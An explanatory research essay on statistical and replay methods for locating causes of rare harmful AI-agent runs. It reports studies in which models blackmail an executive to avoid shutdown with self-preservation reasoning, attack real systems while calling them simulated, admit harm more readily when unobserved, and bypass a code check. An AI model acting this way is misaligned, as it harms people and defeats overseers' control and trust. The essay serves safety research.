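In these tests, the models were right that the system was simulated, so we can't tell how many of the same actions they would take if the evidence pointed to a real one. Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real use. The program that ran the tests was also designed to provoke bad behavior. The real incidents show that a model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this, because many training environments are simulations. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that recent models still sometimes reason in this biased way, though much less often than older ones.

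One could keep only the test runs in which the model shows no suspicion. In the example, this would restore the 67%, because the agent behaves normally in those runs. But Anthropic cites evaluations in its Mythos 5 system card as evidence that models don't always write down everything they think. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words gave signs that the model was representing the environment as real. The tool's output can include fabrications, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. If the tool is right even some of the time, sorting runs by what the model wrote would put some in the wrong group.

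## Why a common feature of harmful runs may not be a cause

Suppose an investigator has a faithful sample of an agent's harmful runs, all correctly labeled. In most of them, the agent wrote that it would skip a check "to save time", which it seldom writes in ordinary runs. This way of thinking may still not cause the harm, so training the agent out of it may not prevent the harm.

Good samples can provide evidence that a feature is common in harmful runs and rare in ordinary ones. But the claims that the feature causes harm and that removing it would prevent harm are predictions about a changed agent, and they can be wrong even when both measurements are right.

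### The enrichment ratio

A feature can be common in harmful runs only because it is common in all runs. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that counting only failed runs would make ordinary steps like opening a file or running a test look suspicious, because agents take them in almost every run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, studied ActBench, a collection of runs in which attackers try to get agents to do something unsafe. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, the attacker's text reached the agent through a reply from an online service, not through a local source such as a file. But 84.6% of all the tasks delivered the text that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that service replies make attacks more likely to work. After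 adjusting for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behavior, they estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. They concluded that the data couldn't show an effect in either direction.

The enrichment ratio makes the comparison explicit. It is the share of harmful runs that contain a feature $F$, divided by the share of all runs that contain it. In ActBench it is almost exactly 1. It can also be written the other way round:

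$$\frac{p(F \mid S)}{p(F)} = \frac{p(F \text{ and } S)}{p(F)\,p(S)} = \frac{p(S \mid F)}{p(S)}$$

The right side is the rate of harm among runs with the feature, divided by the base rate, so a feature with a high ratio is a good predictor of harm. For the disk-space agent, skipping the runbook has a ratio of about 34 (67% divided by 2%). The middle expression stays the same if $F$ and $S$ are swapped, so we can't use the ratio to determine whether the feature causes harm, harm causes the feature, or something else causes both.

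For example, an agent that discovers it has deleted a live table may apologize. The apology would appear in many harmful runs and almost no others, but an agent that never apologized would delete just as many tables. A cause can also be equally common in harmful and harmless runs, which gives it a ratio of exactly 1. The disk-space agent has permission to delete live tables in every run, and removing that permission would prevent all the harm.

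### When something else causes both

The apology is easy to dismiss because it comes after the damage. The "to save time" sentence comes before it, so timing doesn't help.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks are urgent. The sentence appears in 90% of urgent runs and 5% of the others. Harm occurs in one urgent run in 10,000 and one other run in a million, whether or not the agent writes the sentence. A billion runs would look like this:

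| | All runs | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with the sentence | 90,000,000 | 9,000 |
| Urgent, without it | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Not urgent, with the sentence | 45,000,000 | 45 |
| Not urgent, without it | 855,000,000 | 855 |

The sentence appears in 83% of harmful runs and 13.5% of all runs, an enrichment ratio of about 6. Runs with the sentence end in harm 31 times as often as runs without it. Yet deleting the sentence from every run would not prevent harm in any of the 10,900 harmful runs. Urgency is a confounder that makes both the sentence and the harm more likely.

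The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, describes the difference as one between seeing and doing. The probability $p(S \mid F)$ is the rate of harm in runs where we see the sentence. Pearl writes $p(S \mid do(F))$ for the rate we would get by making the agent write it. If urgency is the only thing that affects both the sentence and the harm, we can calculate the second from ordinary runs:

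$$p(S \mid do(F)) = \sum_z p(S \mid F, z)\, p(z)$$

Here $z$ is whether the task is urgent. The sum is $0.1 \times 0.0001 + 0.9 \times 0.000001$, or 10.9 in a million, and it is the same if we prevent the agent from writing the sentence. In runs where the agent writes the sentence without our intervention, the rate of harm is 67 in a million, because two-thirds of those runs are urgent, whereas the formula weights urgent tasks by their normal share of 10%.

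The calculation works only if someone recorded which tasks were urgent and there is no other confounder. Pearl notes that with three variables related in this way, those assumptions can't be confirmed or refuted from the data. A larger sample would make the 83% more precise, but it wouldn't show what happens when someone removes the sentence. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation alone is enough to answer questions about interventions.

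The sentence is still useful as a warning. A monitor that flagged every run containing it would catch 83% of the harmful runs while flagging only 13.5% of all runs, although just one in 15,000 flagged runs would be harmful. Training the agent to stop writing the sentence would remove that warning without preventing any harm.

The figures for the disk-space agent also don't show whether skipping the runbook causes harm. Reading the runbook may teach the agent which tables are live, in which case making it read the runbook every time would cut the rate of harm from 14.9 to 5 in a million. Or the agent may decide early in 2% of runs to hurry, which makes it both skip the runbook and delete things carelessly. Making it read the runbook might then have no effect. Both explanations fit every number given for the agent so far and give the same harm posterior.

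A feature that appears in every harmful run and in no harmless one may still not be a cause of the harm. In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) studied six ordinary software applications (not AI agents) that failed intermittently on the same input. They found 292 features that appeared in every failed run and in no successful one, such as a function that returned nothing or two processes that touched the same data at once. Only 29 of these features were part of the chain of events that led to a failure. In a program that connects to a database, 14 features matched the crashes perfectly, but only three belonged to the chain, which began when two processes used the same array index at the same time. The others were symptoms or coincidences. To find the 29, the researchers forced features back to their normal values and checked whether the program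 still failed.

### Independent faults that look like rivals

Selecting harmful runs can also create links between features that are unrelated. Take a simpler agent that deletes a live table whenever either of two things goes wrong. The runbook wrongly lists a live table as safe to remove in 1% of runs, and the agent misreads a table's name in 1% of runs. Neither fault affects the other. Out of 10,000 runs, the averages are:

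| | Agent misreads the name | Agent reads it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook is wrong | 1 (harmful) | 99 (harmful) |
| Runbook is right | 99 (harmful) | 9,801 (harmless) |

A wrong runbook and a misread name each appear in about half of the 199 harmful runs. The agent misreads the name in only 1% of the harmful runs with a wrong runbook, and in all of those with a correct one. An investigator who sees only the harmful runs might think that an accurate runbook makes the agent careless, and advise against correcting a wrong one.

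In the full set of runs, the agent misreads the name 1% of the time, whatever the runbook contains. The two faults appear to exclude each other in the harmful runs because that sample leaves out the 9,801 runs with neither fault. Statisticians call this collider bias. When harm requires two conditions at once, selecting harmful runs has the opposite effect and makes the conditions seem to always occur together, like the disk-space agent's deletions and broken backups.

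Correcting the runbook would prevent 99 of the 199 deletions. In the one run where both faults occurred, correcting the runbook alone would not prevent the deletion, and neither would only stopping the agent from misreading names. Fariha and colleagues define a cause as something without which the failure would not have happened, so neither fault counts as a cause in that run. They say this is why their method doesn't handle failures with alternative causes. That is a serious restriction for an agent that can cause the same harm in several ways.

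### Typical runs that never happen

An investigator who averages harmful runs can describe something the agent never does. If the disk-space agent's careless accidents take about five commands and its careful ones about 25, the average might be about 12, though no accident is close to that length.

Features that are each common in harmful runs may never all occur together. Suppose every file leak by an office agent involves exactly two of three features: a rushed task, a mistyped address, and a mislabeled file. If each pair is equally common, each feature appears in two-thirds of the leaks, so a profile of the typical leak would include all three. A developer who built a test around that profile would be testing for an accident that doesn't occur, because no actual leak has all three features.

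### The agent's own explanation

The "to save time" sentence is more persuasive as an explanation than a feature such as the number of commands, because the agent gives it as a reason for its action, but statistically it is still just a feature of the run.

The reason an agent states for an action can be a cause of it, because the agent rereads its own text before choosing what to do next. But the agent may have written the reason to justify an action it would have taken anyway, or urgency may have led to both the reason and the action.

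Anthropic found evidence that one belief its models held or professed during break-ins helped cause the attacks and that another did not. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it admitted more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If its stated belief had kept the attack going, weaker evidence should have changed its actions more. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed it was authorized to attack its target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it wasn't. In other experiments, the self-preservation reasons that models gave had little effect on what they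 did.

### Repeated runs as a natural experiment

Comparing runs of the same agent on the same task removes many confounders. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses this comparison to study why agents fail at tasks they can do. It analyzes real agent runs averaging about 20 rounds of tool use, but it covers ordinary task failures, not harm.

The data came from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as email, calendars and online stores. For 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Neither the model nor the task could explain the difference, because both were the same within each combination.

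Lee then measured how closely each run followed the usual path. A task's usual tools are those that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's score is the number of usual tools it used divided by the number of tools in either the run or the usual set, so a run that used exactly the usual tools scores 1.

In the 488 combinations of model and task with enough data, successful runs scored on average 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of that size goes with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The gap was not distinguishable from zero during the first half of the run and was clear only near the end. An unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift from the usual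 path and that this drift causes them to fail.

The design supports the association well, but the data don't fully support the causal conclusion. Chance varies the whole run, not just the choice of tools. An agent that misreads a file early on may both fail and start trying unusual tools, and a list of tool names wouldn't show the misreading. The late gap and the strings of unusual calls fit this explanation as well as Lee's, because a stuck agent will probably try one thing after another. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both adherence and success, and leaves a direct experiment to later work.

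The score may also partly measure failure itself. In Lee's example task, the usual tools fetch data, write a file and mark the task as finished. The failed run matched the successful one for five steps, then switched to a different fetching tool and made 32 more unusual calls without writing the file. A run that never writes the file will score low whatever went wrong earlier.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. A plain restart doesn't need that assumption, because it replaces the whole run and works as long as the score predicts failure, but it would probably gain less. About 49% of all runs in the mixed combinations succeeded, so a plain restart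 would raise the success rate by four or five percentage points if the restarted runs were spread evenly across those combinations.

### Comparing, grouping and ranking

When harm is rare, three attempts at each task would almost never include a harmful run. But once a sampler has produced one, it is easy to get harmless runs for comparison, because nearly every new attempt at the same task will be harmless.

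In the urgent-task example, an investigator could pair each harmful run with a harmless run of the same task. About 92% of the harmful runs are urgent, so about 92% of their partners would be too, and the sentence would appear in 83% of both groups. The enrichment ratio would fall from 6 to 1, removing the reason to suspect the sentence. This works even if the investigator hasn't thought of urgency, because runs of the same task are equally urgent.

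Matching can also hide a real cause if the runs are matched on something that happened after it. Suppose an investigator pairs the disk-space agent's harmful runs with harmless ones in which it also deleted the live table. The agent skipped the runbook in 67% of the runs in each group, since the groups differ only in whether the backup worked. Skipping the runbook would look irrelevant, even if it caused most of the deletions. The investigator should match on what was settled before the suspected cause occurred, such as the task, the instructions and the state of the files.

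Harmful runs are also useful for sorting accidents into groups and estimating how common each group is. This avoids a misleading average across different kinds of accidents, and it shows the most a repair to one group could achieve. If 33% of the disk-space agent's accidents happen after it reads the runbook, a repair that affects only those runs can prevent at most 33% of accidents, whatever their cause.

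The samples can also suggest which possible causes to test first. Ranking them requires both the enrichment ratio and the share of harmful runs that contain the feature. In the urgent-task example, an odd phrase that appeared in 1 of every 1,000 harmful runs and in no harmless runs would have a ratio of about 92,000, but removing it could prevent at most 0.1% of the harm.

In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a ranking works for teams of agents. Their method, FAMAS, repeats a failed task several times, uses a language model to match actions that are the same but worded differently, and ranks the actions in the original run by how strongly they are associated with failure. In one case, the agents had to find a figure in a university paper about feeding a dragon. Failed runs often contained the same poorly worded web search, while in successful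 runs the agents usually searched in another way. A language model given only the failed record picked a later "file not found" error as the cause.

FAMAS ranked the action labelled as decisive first in 29% of 184 failed runs, compared with about 20% for the best earlier method. The top-ranked action is a useful place to start looking, but a developer who repaired it without checking further would be repairing the wrong action about seven times in ten.

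## Finding causes by rerunning from a chosen step

An association between an action and harm is only a reason to suspect that the action caused the harm. An investigator can test this by replay, which means restoring the agent and its environment to their state before a chosen step, redrawing or replacing the action there, and letting the same agent continue to the end. Each continuation is partly random, so the investigator repeats this many times and compares how often harm follows each action. Every continuation starts from the same task, files and earlier agent output, so these can't be confounders.

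Researchers can redraw an action, letting the agent choose again from its usual probabilities, or replace it with a particular action, such as reading the runbook. They have replayed long runs that failed because coding and office agents did the work wrongly. In the main experiment on harmful behavior, which concerns blackmail, researchers reran only the reasoning behind a single reply.

### The harm curve of one run

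An investigator can repeatedly continue the run from successive points without changing anything before them. The share of continuations from each point that end in harm estimates the prefix harm probability there. These estimates form a curve that starts at the base rate and ends at one, and a jump in the curve marks a step after which harm was much more likely.

Take a run in which the disk-space agent skipped the runbook, deleted the live table and had a broken backup. If the backup broke before the run began, an exact copy of the server has a broken backup in every continuation. The investigator can also let chance decide the state of the backup each time, which gives a different curve:

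| Point in the run | Chance of harm, backup left to chance | Chance of harm, broken backup restored |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0000149 | 0.0003 |
| The agent has skipped the runbook | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| The agent has deleted the live table | 0.05 | 1 |
| The check has found a broken backup | 1 | 1 |

Starting each rerun with the backup broken removes this element of chance from the comparison and leaves the agent's choices. It also makes harm 20 times as common, so the comparison needs many fewer continuations.

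The size of a jump in risk depends on whether it is measured by subtraction or by ratio. In the right-hand column, the chance of harm rises by about 0.01 when the agent skips the runbook and by 0.99 when it deletes the table, so by subtraction the deletion accounts for 99% of the rise. The ratios are much closer, since skipping the runbook multiplies the risk by 34 and deleting the table multiplies it by 100. Subtraction works well for failures that were about as likely as not from the start. When harm is rare, it attributes nearly all the risk to the last few steps, because the risk before them was tiny whatever the agent did.

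A jump also measures the agent's action relative to what the agent usually does at that step, so redrawing can't expose a mistake that the agent always makes. If the disk-space agent skipped the runbook in every run, each redraw would skip it too, and the curve would be flat at that step even if reading the runbook would have prevented most accidents.

Replacing the agent's action and rerunning from that step can show whether reading the runbook prevents deletions or whether hurry causes both the skipping and the deletions, which the harm posterior leaves open. The investigator takes runs in which the agent is about to skip the runbook, keeps everything it has written so far, and makes it read the runbook instead. About one continuation in 10,000 will delete the live table if reading prevents deletions, compared with about one in 100 if hurry is the cause. A thousand continuations would therefore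 probably contain no deletions in the first case and about ten in the second.

### Where coding agents lose a task

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured curves of this kind for the chance of success. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, and an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B that could take up to 100 steps. They selected 47 failed runs from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts.

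For each run, they re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container and checked every output against the record. They then let the agent continue eight times from every fifth step up to the fiftieth, and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between. Measuring the success rate across a run took 331 continuations on average.

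In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The action at that step was usually unremarkable. In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the bug was in another part of the code and ran a harmless file search. None of the 32 continuations from the end of that step succeeded.

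The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and mark the earliest mistake. On the Matplotlib run, three of them chose step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis, and the fourth chose step 49, where a test passed. Over all 47 runs, the models made 162 marks, and the measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of them (66%). Results for a second, weaker agent were similar. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marks that the researchers could test.

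These results are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. An agent can recover from a real mistake, so the earliest mistake may not affect the outcome much. Some tests of marked steps used only 16 continuations on each side, which is too few to detect a small drop. But only 4 of the 95 different steps tested had a large drop, of 0.2 or more.

In only 7 of 188 answers did the judges name the step with the largest drop. Replay can't reliably locate that step either. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step 28% of the time. Estimating when a run had become nearly hopeless was more reliable than identifying the step that ruined it.

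The curves did predict when a fresh start would give the agent a better chance of success than continuing. The researchers restarted the agent at such points 240 times, and it succeeded in 39% of these restarts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

### Repairing a run with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a model could read a failed run and repair it by replacing one action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, issuing refunds, handling product recalls and sending emails. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and chose one step in each run and an action to replace it. The simulator restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement, and ran the original agent from there five times.

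An agent may succeed on a second try without any help, so the researchers ran a placebo. They put the agent's original action back at the same step and again let the agent continue five times. A repair's score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. The placebo matters because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers picked a step at random and kept the original action.

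The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't undo.

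An action that repairs a run need not correct the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or issue the right refund would repair the run. Both repairs score well, but only reading the policy addresses the cause of the error. In one of the actual failures, the agent had omitted an email to a customer or written it incorrectly. Nine models replaced the email near the end, which raised the success rate from one in five to at least four in five. Two others went back nine steps and looked up an order, which raised the success rate from zero in five to three in five.

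The harm posterior could help choose between such repairs. If the agent misses the policy in many harmful runs, but those runs end in different wrong actions, repairing the step where it misses the policy addresses them all.

### The reasoning that precedes blackmail

Replay can also start in the middle of a model's reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Branches* to test whether the reasons models give for blackmail lead them to commit it. In the scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. The researchers collected 20 responses ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They cut each response before every sentence of its reasoning and generated 100 continuations from each cut.

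Removing a sentence once may have little effect, because the model often expresses the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stopped reappearing. They compared outcomes in continuations where the idea never reappeared with outcomes when the sentence was present.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four removals. Their absence changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the responses ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a shift of about three percentage points in that share. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

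The result for plans is hard to interpret because the comparison keeps only the continuations in which an idea never comes back, which selects them by what happened after the cut. A model that never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone will rarely carry it out, so removing the plan would seem to matter even if the sentence at the cut had no influence. This selection should also exaggerate the effect of self-preservation, so the finding that its effect is tiny is more convincing. Macar and colleagues still don't treat that finding as proof that the models have no drive for self-preservation, because such a drive could influence them without appearing in the text.

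The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail and a related behavior, whistleblowing, by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other responses. For the rest, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at that point and chose one with the right meaning. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten or borrowed ones, whose effects were small and unstable, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the sentences the model generated at that point had no visible effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 25% to 28% of the others.

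A language model's next words depend only on the text so far, so the model has no separate record of whether it wrote a sentence or someone pasted it in. Any difference in how it continues must come from the wording and how well it fits the earlier text. If someone replaces an agent's action with a command that clashes with what the agent has just written, the agent may ignore the result or undo it, and a real cause of harm will look harmless.

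### Steps that cause harm together

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it. In the disk-space run with the broken backup restored, redrawing the decision to delete the table prevents harm 99% of the time. Redrawing the decision about the runbook prevents it 99.97% of the time, mostly because the agent also decides again whether to delete the table. Redrawing an irrelevant earlier command, such as one that prints the date, would prevent harm just as often.

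In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) deals with this by choosing the latest step at which a redraw still makes a statistically clear difference. In the disk-space run, that step is the deletion. This rule finds the last chance to prevent the harm, which may be the right place for a safeguard, but it can miss a joint cause.

For example, suppose a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the later step alone cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, which cuts the chance to 0.09. The two effects, 0.70 and 0.91, add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps reduces the chance by only 0.91. The latest-step rule would select only the later step, even though the bad outcome needed both.

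Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the effect fairly. One starts with every step redrawn and restores the original actions one at a time, noting how much each restoration raises the chance of a bad outcome. A step's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. Here, restoring the first step raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.3 if it comes first, and from 0.3 to 1 if it comes second:

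$$\text{share} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

The other step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to the full 0.91. In a test with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, Shah's method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two causes and about zero for the third.

That test used a small artificial model with known answers, and Shah's other demonstrations used imitation tools. With a real agent, computing Shapley values requires keeping a late action while redrawing earlier ones, which may produce a run that makes no sense, such as one where the agent deletes a table it never looked up. A run of 20 steps also has about a million combinations of steps to keep and redraw, so one can test only a sample of them.

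### What cannot be rewound

Replaying a run from a chosen step requires the exact state of the environment at that step, which a record of the agent's text doesn't contain. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, cite hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time as obstacles. For example, a tester can restore a database from a snapshot but can't undo the disclosure of a password to a stranger.

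Even in a controlled environment, rerunning an agent may not reproduce the recorded run. Shen and colleagues ran their agents in containers without network access and could reproduce only 70 of 94 recorded runs. In most of the others, a command printed something that changed each time, such as a random token or a list in a different order. The researchers dropped those runs, so their results underrepresent runs in which agents use such commands.

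For real incidents, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that companies save at least the full record of messages and snapshots of the file system. If the agent used a live service, another language model could imitate the service's replies. The replay would then show how the agent responds to an imitation, and the agent may behave differently if it notices. The company also has to keep the model available, which OpenAI had not done for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

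### Harm that rarely recurs

Shen and colleagues left out tasks that their agent nearly always solved. When the agent fails such a task, the failure is bad luck, and most continuations of that run succeed unless they start late in it. Rare harm poses the same problem, because the share of continuations that end in harm stays close to zero until almost the end of the run.

With the backup broken again, all 1,000 continuations from just after the deletion would end in harm, compared with about ten of 1,000 from just after the agent skipped the runbook. There is a 74% chance that none of 1,000 continuations from the start would. If none did, the investigator could say that the risk at the start was probably below 0.3%, so skipping the runbook probably raised it at least roughly threefold. The true factor is 34. It makes sense to work backward from the end of the run and stop when harm becomes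 too rare to measure.

Placebo comparisons also become hard to interpret when harm is rare. Suppose reading the runbook prevents deletions, and making the agent read it raises the share of harmless continuations from 99% to 99.99%. ReplayRCA's scoring would count this as a repair of about one percentage point, although it removes 99% of the risk. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by excluding rare accidents and using only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts and seldom recovered from when rerun.

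An investigator can count an event more common than harm, as the test that counts deletions does. The methods that sample rare harm in stages or from an altered agent can also start from a saved state instead of the beginning of a task. They would then estimate one point on the curve at a time, with the same risk of missing a route to harm.

### One run, many runs and training

Finding the step that led to harm in one run doesn't explain why the agent causes that kind of harm. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the instructions tell the model to analyze what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction of this kind. Redrawing the model's sentences can't reveal the instruction's effect, because the instruction is in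 every run before the model writes anything.

To find what causes a class of harmful runs, investigators have to change the situation and measure the rate again over many new runs. In another example from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library, but a check blocked the commit because of existing errors in the code. The model bypassed the check in 13% of runs. The investigators suspected that it was avoiding the work of fixing the errors. As they reduced the number of errors, the bypass rate fell smoothly, as expected if they were right.

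Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of test for odd behaviors in single replies. Their system samples 30 replies to a prompt, and an investigator model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs. They treat the measured effects as reliable, but not the investigator model's explanations. They warn that it is hard to design an edit that changes only the suspected cause. Models with tools for reading the tested model's internal activity predicted the effects of the edits no better than models that only read the transcript.

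Neither kind of test shows how training produced the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to check whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened it. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its models' break-ins and found no single cause. The reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more training tasks about alignment reduced it, but as with repairs to a single run, a remedy that works doesn't identify the original cause. To find the cause, a developer would have to retrain the model without the suspected tasks and compare the two models, which takes far more compute than rerunning an agent.

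### Replaying a sample of harmful runs

Posterior sampling and replay each supply what the other lacks. A faithful sample gives the proportions of different accidents but not their causes, while replay tests causes in one run that may not be typical. One could combine them as follows:

1. Collect harmful runs in their true proportions, with importance weights if necessary.
2. Replay each run from successive points, working backward, to measure its harm curve.
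3. Record where the curve jumps, and group similar steps from different runs.
4. Add up the weights in each group to estimate how often harmful runs become committed at that kind of step.
5. Replace the suspect action in many of the runs, and compare the results with a placebo.

The whole curve is worth keeping, not just the point of commitment. In the disk-space example with the broken backup restored, every harmful run becomes committed when the agent deletes the table. Counting those points would not show that the risk had already risen 34-fold in the 67% of runs that skipped the runbook.

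The jumps can be averaged if one measures them by ratio. For each step of a harmful run, take the logarithm of the chance of harm after the step divided by the chance before it. Within any run, these logarithms add up to $\log(1/p(S))$, because the intermediate values cancel. With the backup left to chance, they are:

| | Runs that skipped the runbook | Runs that read it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
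| Decision about the runbook | 3.5 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| Deletion of the live table | 4.6 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Broken backup | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Each average is also a KL divergence, which measures how far the choices or events at that step in harmful runs differ from those in ordinary runs that have reached the same point. In this example, the deletion accounts for 55% of the total, bad luck with the backup for 27% and the runbook for 18%. Harmful runs from the reckless agent would distort these averages if they weren't weighted. Nearly all of them skip the runbook, so the averages would be 3.5 for the runbook and 4.6 for the deletion, and a developer would think the runbook nearly as important as the deletion. Even with weights, the averages can't reveal habits that harmful and ordinary runs share, so the last step of the procedure replaces actions.

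Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per curve. At that rate, one curve for each of 100 harmful runs would take about 33,000 continuations, or a little over two days with ten-minute runs on 100 copies of the server. Curves for rare harm would take more continuations, since they studied tasks that the agent solved about half the time.

Chemists already combine the two methods to study rare events such as protein folding. The committor is their term for the chance of reaching the final state from a given point. *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish* (2025) starts with a rough guess at the committor and uses it to sample rare transitions in stages. It then reweights those samples, trains a neural network on them to improve the estimate, and repeats the process.

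Nobody seems to have published the full combination for rare harm by language-model agents. Macar and colleagues came close when they replayed 20 blackmail responses from each model, but they studied single replies and averaged the effects by type of sentence. Shen and colleagues recorded where runs became hopeless, but they studied ordinary coding failures. They also chose runs by length and took at most three per task, so their counts don't give the proportions among all failures. Anthropic reran its models from points in real incidents, which gives strong evidence about a few runs but doesn't show how typical those runs are.

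The sampling may already produce some of the necessary data. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the sampler cuts a text at a random point and has the model write a new ending, which is a replay from that point. Samplers of this kind usually need only the accepted texts, but the rejected endings also show how often the unwanted outcome follows from each cut. Each cut would usually have only one new ending, so an investigator would have to pool cuts from similar points in different runs to get a usable curve.
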